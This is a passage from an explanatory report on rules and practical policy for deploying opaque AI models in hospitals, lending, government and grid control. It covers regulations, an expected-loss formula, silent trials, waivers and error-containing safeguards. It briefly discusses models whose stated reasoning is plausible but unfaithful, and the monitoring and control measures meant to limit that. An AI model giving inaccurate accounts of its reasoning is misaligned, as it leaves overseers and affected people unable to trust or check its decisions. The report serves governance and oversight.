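The ruling covers only decisions made solely by automated means, because the GDPR right is limited to those. But companies can't always avoid it by adding a human approver. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A nurse who carefully assesses each patient before choosing a category is probably outside this rule, but the hospital has a weaker case if nurses accept almost every category the program suggests.

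### US government agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. This could include a model that assesses disability claims or helps diagnose patients at a veterans' hospital.

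Before using such a model, an agency must test it in conditions similar to its real use and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the model, train the staff who use it and make sure people can step in when necessary. It should also consult users and the public. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. One ground for a waiver is that compliance would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. Suppliers should check for later changes to the memorandum, because a 2026 executive order has already led the OCC to rename AI "super intelligence" in its framework.

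M-25-21 mostly covers performance and oversight. It doesn't require agencies to choose models with readable reasoning, and a model's stated reasoning couldn't replace the tests the memo requires. But agencies still owe people reasons under older law. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a request. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that people must get adequate notice of the reasons, and a chance to respond, before the government ends their welfare payments.

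These duties require the agency to give grounds it will defend, so an official can't simply pass on what the model wrote. If the model's reasoning is that a claimant earns too much, the official should check the payslip and the legal limit, then state both in the letter. The letter could still omit another factor that affected the decision, such as nationality.

### How the rules compare

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. It leaves out laws, such as the Illinois audit law, that apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

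| Rule | Who must act | What they must provide | Would stated reasoning be enough? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | Software developer | Advice whose basis a clinician can review | No, but it could supply the part about the patient | In force, with guidance from January 2026 |
| US medical device regulation | Software developer | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | No | In force |
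| US credit refusal notices | Lender | Specific and accurate main reasons | Only if it gives the real reasons | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | Bank | Testing and monitoring that suit the risk | Not addressed, because generative AI is excluded | April 2026, not enforceable |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 and 26 | Developer and deployer | Records, instructions and human oversight | No, but it could help with oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
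| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Formally since August 2026, but its use before December 2027 is doubtful |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Company making the automated decision | The procedure and principles it actually applied | Only if it is accurate, short and clear | In force, with the ruling from February 2025 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Tests, an impact assessment, oversight and appeals | No | Deadline passed in April 2026 |

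None of these rules sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. Regulation B and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling come closest, because they require companies to give the factors or procedure they actually used. But neither requires them to change those factors and check that the model responds as the explanation implies. The bureau's 2022 warning about validating post-hoc explanations went further but didn't specify a method either.

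The other rules leave even more room for an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. To meet the FDA's fourth criterion, a developer could correctly list asthma among a program's inputs and describe its training data, but a doctor might still not learn that asthma makes the program rate patients as less urgent. Under Article 86, a deployer could give a seemingly clear explanation without knowing whether the model's own account is true.

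A lender that leaves the real reason out of a credit denial letter violates Regulation B, but the applicant can't tell from the letter that it is missing. The lender may not know either, unless it has rerun the model with the applicant's details changed.

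## Choosing a model when its reasoning cannot be inspected

The rules in medicine, lending and government mostly leave a hospital free to choose between an accurate but opaque model and a less accurate one with reasoning that staff can read. The hospital can compare them by estimating the harm each would do per patient after nurses correct the errors they notice, then adding the cost of the nurses' checking.

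### The expected loss per case

The expected loss per case is

*L* = *e* × (1 − *c*) × *K* + *R*.

Here *e* is the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, *K* is the average cost of an error they miss, and *R* is the cost of review.

The figures in this example are illustrative. The opaque triage program puts 3% of patients in the wrong category, and nurses catch 20% of those errors because some categories look wrong at a glance. The reviewable program is wrong for 4% of patients, but nurses who read its reasoning catch 50% of its errors. A missed error costs $10,000 on average, since most do little harm but a few are fatal. Reading the reasoning adds $15 per patient, which covers a minute of a nurse's time and the harm that the delay does to patients still waiting.

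Opaque program: 0.03 × 0.80 × $10,000 = $240

Reviewable program: 0.04 × 0.50 × $10,000 + $15 = $215

The reviewable program is better by $25 per patient, or $2.5 million a year for a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients, even though it makes a third more errors.

The most accurate model isn't always the best one for people to work with, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). They consider a person who can either accept a model's answer or work the case out alone, which takes extra effort. In the hospital's terms, a nurse should accept the program's category if

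program's confidence ≥ nurse's own accuracy − (cost of reassessing the patient ÷ *K*).

If nurses working alone are right 97% of the time and reassessing a patient costs $100, they should accept any category the program assigns with at least 96% confidence. The program's accuracy matters most in the cases where it is confident, because nurses reassess the others.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected benefit to the human-AI team rather than accuracy. On four real datasets, about credit, re-arrest and deaths in hospital, the benefit calculated from the models' confidence mostly rose, but the benefit measured from right and wrong decisions fell on all four. A hospital should therefore test a model before relying on it, even if its calculated benefit is favourable.

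### What would reverse the result

Small changes to the figures can make the opaque program the better choice.

| Change to the example | Opaque program | Reviewable program |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240 | $215 |
| Nurses catch only 40% of the reviewable program's errors | $240 | $255 |
| Reading the reasoning leads nurses to overturn 1% of correct categories | $240 | $311 |
| The opaque program is wrong for 2.5% of patients | $200 | $215 |
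| An error costs $1,000 | $24 | $35 |
| An error costs $100,000 | $2,400 | $2,015 |

The reviewable program breaks even if nurses catch about 44% of its errors, since 0.04 × 0.5625 × $10,000 + $15 = $240. In experiments, people's detection rates ranged from 39% for missing steps to more than 95% for planted mistakes in short problems, so the assumed 50% could easily be too high or too low.

To distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 44%, the hospital would need a test that includes about 250 errors. At an error rate of 4%, that would require about 6,000 patients, or three weeks of admissions, and doctors would have to independently establish the right category for each patient.

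Wrongly overturning correct answers can cost as much as missing errors. The reviewable program assigns the right category to 96% of patients. If reading its reasoning leads nurses to change 1% of those correct categories, and each change costs $10,000, the average loss per patient rises by 0.96 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $96. The program's $25 advantage disappears if nurses wrongly overturn one correct category in 384. Nurses may also overturn some of the opaque program's correct answers, so the hospital should count only the difference between the two programs' losses from these changes.

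Higher stakes favour the reviewable program only if nurses catch enough errors. If they catch 50%, it is the better choice whenever an error costs more than $3,750. At 40%, both programs let the same number of errors through, so the hospital pays $15 per patient for no reduction in errors. Below 40%, the reviewable program lets more errors through, so higher stakes strengthen the case for the opaque program. A rule that critical uses must always have readable reasoning could therefore do the most harm in the most critical uses, unless someone has checked that reviewers can use the reasoning.

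### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the same result whether the opaque program's 3,000 errors a year affect patients at random or affect the same group every time. If they all affect patients with asthma, the program is dangerous for those patients, but the average doesn't show it. A nurse who recognises the pattern after ten cases could get the program withdrawn before it makes the other 2,990 errors, but the formula counts only the errors the nurse caught directly. This is a reason to value readable reasoning more highly than the formula implies. But if the reasoning never mentions asthma, nurses may miss all 3,000 errors, and an average catch rate of 50% would not show this either.

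The error rates also come from past patients. If a new illness makes both programs wrong for one more patient in every hundred, the opaque program's loss rises by $80 and the reviewable program's by $50, as long as nurses catch the same share of errors as before. They may catch a smaller share, because an unfamiliar illness can make bad reasoning harder to recognise.

Finally, the formula adds up losses across everyone, so a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh any unfairness to one person, such as a Houston teacher who couldn't check their score. A deployer should first rule out models that would keep it from meeting its duties to individuals, then use the formula to compare the rest.

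### Refusing the use or choosing a weaker model

If the developer of the better model hides its reasoning, the hospital can refuse to use it. Whether that helps patients depends on how well staff do without it. If nurses working alone put 5% of patients in the wrong category, the expected loss is $500, and refusing both programs would harm patients. If they are wrong for 2%, the loss is $200, and the hospital should buy neither program unless one of them saves a lot of time. Refusal makes most sense when an error would be irreversible, no other safeguard would stop it, and no realistic test could rule it out. It is also right when the hospital must give reasons that the model can't reliably supply.

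US federal agencies don't have to refuse a model just because they can't inspect it. If an agency has no access to a model's code or data, the White House budget office (OMB) tells it to query the model directly, or to give the supplier test cases and get the results back. Querying is safer, because a supplier that has seen the test cases could adjust the model to pass them.

A weaker model with readable reasoning is a good choice if its measured figures give a better result in the formula. With language models, the hospital may be able to use a smaller model that reasons at greater length, but it shouldn't then shorten the reasoning to save time. Guan and colleagues doubt that organisations could safely rely on future AI systems if monitoring programs saw only the systems' actions or short reasoning, unless such monitoring became much better.

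### Rules and answers that people can check

A strong model can also help without making any decisions about patients. The hospital could give it past records and ask for a scoring table with no more than eight items. Doctors would read every item, remove any that made no medical sense, such as one that deducted a point for asthma, and test the table on later patients. After that, the hospital would use only the table. The model's hidden reasoning wouldn't matter, because the table would contain everything that affected a patient's category.

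Doctors would need to review the table only once. If this took 200 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $20,000, or 20 cents per patient in the first year, compared with $15 per patient for reading the reasoning each time. If nurses caught half of the table's errors at no further cost, the table could be wrong for up to 4.3% of patients and still match the reviewable program.

This works when the important facts fit into a few columns, and less well when a lot depends on how a patient describes the pain. The resulting program also has to be short, because one with thousands of lines would be about as hard to review as a very long chain of reasoning.

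If the task is too complicated for a short rule, the hospital can ask for answers that staff or software can verify. For example, if the model cites specific results, such as a potassium level, a simple program could check each one against the record and send any it couldn't confirm to a nurse. This would only verify what the model included, so the hospital would need a separate check for facts the model left out.

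### Advice and reversible actions

The hospital could use the opaque model only for advice, or only for actions that staff can undo. Canada's government takes a similar approach to decisions about the public. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts these decisions into four levels, based partly on how long their effects last and whether they can be reversed. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

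A human decision-maker who approves almost everything isn't much of a safeguard. The hospital should check how often nurses overrule the model and how they respond to errors planted in a training exercise. The US memorandum sensibly allows an agency to treat a use as high-impact even if a person oversees it.

An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices a mistake before it does harm, so a hospital might let an opaque model book routine appointments but not discharge patients.

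### Running the model silently first

Before a model affects anyone, the hospital can run it in a *silent trial*. As *STEP* (2026) explains, a fixed version of the model runs on live data in the setting where the hospital plans to use it, but clinicians don't see its predictions.

A silent trial can reveal failures that tests on held-back data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from its training data. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, its AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

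The researchers first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main problem was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached at least 0.91 in a second silent trial. The fault didn't affect anyone's care, because the doctors never saw the predictions. Someone reading an explanation of one prediction would probably not have thought to check the file format.

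A triage model might also fail because its developer trained it on complete hospital records, if it learned to depend on blood results that don't exist when a patient arrives. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends running a model silently through the hospital's own data systems to find delays and missing information, then using the findings to set explicit limits on its use. For example, the hospital might use the model only after the first blood tests.

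A silent trial can measure the error rate but not the catch rate, because nobody is reviewing the model's answers. It also can't show what happens once staff start following the advice, which is when the asthma rule would have become dangerous.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics, tested a language model that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the warnings. For the other half, the model ran in the background and recorded the warnings it would have shown, so Penda could compare what clinicians did in similar situations with and without a warning. A hospital could use this design to measure how nurses respond to a triage model.

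A supplier's claim that its model has passed a silent trial may be weak evidence that the model works. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against patients' actual conditions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that there are no formal guidelines for these trials and warns that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another.

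*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent running for high-risk uses of language models but notes that suppliers release new versions and organisations change their prompts and documents. The hospital should therefore keep its silent test system after the first trial and run every new version through it before nurses see the results.

### A policy in three tiers

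A hospital can turn these choices into a policy that assigns each use to a tier, so that it doesn't have to start again with every purchase. The tier should depend on how much harm the worst realistic error would do, whether staff could undo it in time and how many people it could affect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms and supervisors also tend to set a higher standard for decisions they will have to explain to customers or regulators. So a duty to give reasons can put a use in a higher tier, even if each error would do little harm.

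The table shows one possible policy. Each tier includes the evidence requirements and withdrawal triggers of the tier above it in the table.

| Tier | Evidence required | Who may grant an exception | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: staff can easily undo an error | Tests on the organisation's own cases and regular spot checks | Head of the department | Too many errors, or staff using the model for something more serious |
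| Serious: an error can cause substantial but usually correctable harm | Comparison with a good simple model, a silent trial, a measured catch rate if people review outputs, and tested reasons where people are owed them | A committee independent of the department, for up to a year | An untested new version, or reasons that fail the test |
| Critical: an error can cause irreversible or widespread harm | A controlled live trial, outside review, a tested fallback, and either reasoning that reviewers can use effectively or a check or fixed limit that contains errors | The board, after outside advice, but nobody may waive the fallback or the safeguard against errors | One serious error that the safeguards should have stopped, or the loss of a safeguard |

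The organisation should choose the tier before it counts its safeguards, and treat missing information as a risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, and a higher score means stricter requirements. But its instructions tell officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. An agency that knows little about a supplier's model could therefore get a lower risk rating than one that has found out about the model's faults. Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, account for only 15 of the 169 possible points.

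The threshold for withdrawing a model should be a number, because otherwise managers may keep finding reasons to wait. Suppose the hospital expects an error rate of 3% and checks 500 random cases each month. It would expect 15 errors and could suspend the model if it found 24 or more. If the error rate were still 3%, that would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate had doubled to 6%, the hospital would have nearly a 90% chance of noticing within a month. But a rise to 4% would lead to a suspension in only about one month in five, so the hospital should also watch the trend over several months.

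There isn't much experience to guide the choice of triggers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor and retire clinical models. A hospital should expect to revise its limits after the first year.

### Who should grant exceptions

The US memorandum offers a reasonable starting point for exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only after a written risk assessment of the specific system, and can't delegate the decision. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, where law and policy allow. A small, temporary pilot can skip the usual requirements if the officer approves it, though the agency must still follow them where practicable.

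One weakness is that the same officer may also be responsible for promoting AI. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, adds that some of these officers have expert staff while others do the job alongside unrelated work. The General Services Administration, which manages shared services for the US government, also sends waiver requests to a board of senior leaders. A hospital could copy that arrangement and exclude from the board anyone whose budget or targets depend on the model.

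The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026). Waivers must still comply with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the policy does not require waivers to be independently reviewed, reported to Congress or the public, or given an expiry date. A critical use needs at least one safeguard that nobody in the organisation can waive, because the pressure to make an exception will probably be greatest when the model seems most useful.

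Bowman also warns that one part of the department may reuse a model that another part reviewed for a different purpose. A hospital should approve a model for a particular use, so that one approved for summarising notes would need a new assessment before anyone used it to rank patients.

### A clinical case: emergency triage

Triage is a critical use because sending home someone who is having a heart attack can cause harm that can't be undone. The opaque program's developer hides its reasoning, so the hospital needs another way to limit the harm from the program's errors. The hospital could let the program raise the urgency that a scoring table gives a patient, but never lower it.

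This limit could cause crowding. If the program wrongly moved 5% of patients to a more urgent category, the hospital would have about 14 extra urgent patients a day, who could delay treatment for people who needed it more. A silent trial would show how many extra urgent patients to expect. If the hospital could manage that number, it could introduce the program on randomly chosen shifts and compare waiting times, missed emergencies and deaths.

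The hospital might prefer the reviewable program, since it costs $25 less per patient in the example. But the hospital would first have to show in a live trial that nurses on a busy shift caught at least 44% of the errors without overturning many correct categories. If they didn't, the readable reasoning wouldn't justify the extra errors. Until it had those results, the hospital should apply the same limit to this program.

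The hospital should suspend either program if its developer changes it without notice. It should also investigate every serious missed emergency, since a rare fault might not affect the monthly error rate.

### A credit case: loan applications

Deciding on loan applications is usually a serious use rather than a critical one, because the lender can reconsider a wrong refusal. The lender also has a legal duty to give the real reasons for refusing. If a language model with hidden reasoning made the decision, the lender couldn't be confident that the refusal letter was accurate, so it should not let the model decide. The model could still collect figures from bank statements if software or staff checked them against the originals.

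A complex scoring model with hundreds of variables is easier to justify, because the lender can change an applicant's details and rerun it. The results from Blattner and colleagues support allowing such a model with a targeted explanation if the only alternative is a very simple formula. The lender should also try a readable model with more variables than that formula. If the readable model performs about as well as the complex one, the complex model has no advantage to justify its opacity.

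The lender's calculation depends heavily on whose losses it counts. The lender may lose $100 in profit when it wrongly refuses a small credit card, but an applicant who is wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a home. If the lender counts only its own losses, it will usually conclude that a $15 human review isn't worthwhile. It should also count the applicant's losses, and might then have staff review every mortgage refusal but only a sample of credit card refusals.

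A silent trial wouldn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender would also need to approve a small random share of them, within a fixed budget for losses. If a department wanted to use the model without the required evidence, an independent risk committee would first have to approve the exception and set an end date.

The lender could check its refusal letters by rerunning 200 refusals a month, each with the stated problem corrected. If the stated reason was high debts, lowering them should noticeably improve the score. The lender should also change other factors, since one of them might have a larger effect. If more than four of the 200 letters failed the check, it could stop automated refusals, then write again to applicants who had received the wrong reasons.

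### An infrastructure case: switching on an electricity grid

Suppose a grid operator wants an opaque model to open and close switches so that electricity flows around overloaded lines. Langevin notes that the US government's definition of high-impact AI includes systems that affect critical infrastructure. The operator should treat this as a critical use, because one wrong action could cut off power to hospitals and homes across a region.

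Readable reasoning would be little help if the model had to act within seconds. OMB accepts that requiring human intervention wouldn't be practicable for an automatic safety system that must act immediately. The operator could instead have a conventional program calculate the current that each proposed switching action would produce in every line, and block any action that would overload one. The calculation uses known physical laws, so it doesn't depend on how the model chose the action. But the program needs an accurate map of the grid, and may approve a dangerous action if the map shows an open switch as closed.

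Expected loss is an unreliable guide here. Suppose the model saves $5 million a year but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion blackout. The expected loss from blackouts is $2 million a year, so the model looks worthwhile. If the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $20 million, four times what the model saves. A year without a blackout would hardly help the operator tell which figure was right, because the chance of such a year is 99.9% in the first case and 99% in the second.

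The operator should therefore rely on the blocking program more than on its own estimate of the risk, and nobody should be allowed to switch that program off while the model is in control. The model could start by suggesting plans for the following day, which engineers would test in a simulator. If that went well, the operator could let it control a small part of the grid that staff could quickly disconnect. Introducing it one region at a time would reduce the chance of the same fault causing blackouts everywhere at once.

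The blocking program would also provide an early warning. If the model began proposing more actions that would overload a line, the operator should return to the old control system and investigate, even if the program had blocked every dangerous action. Staff would need to practise running the grid without the model so that they could take over at short notice.
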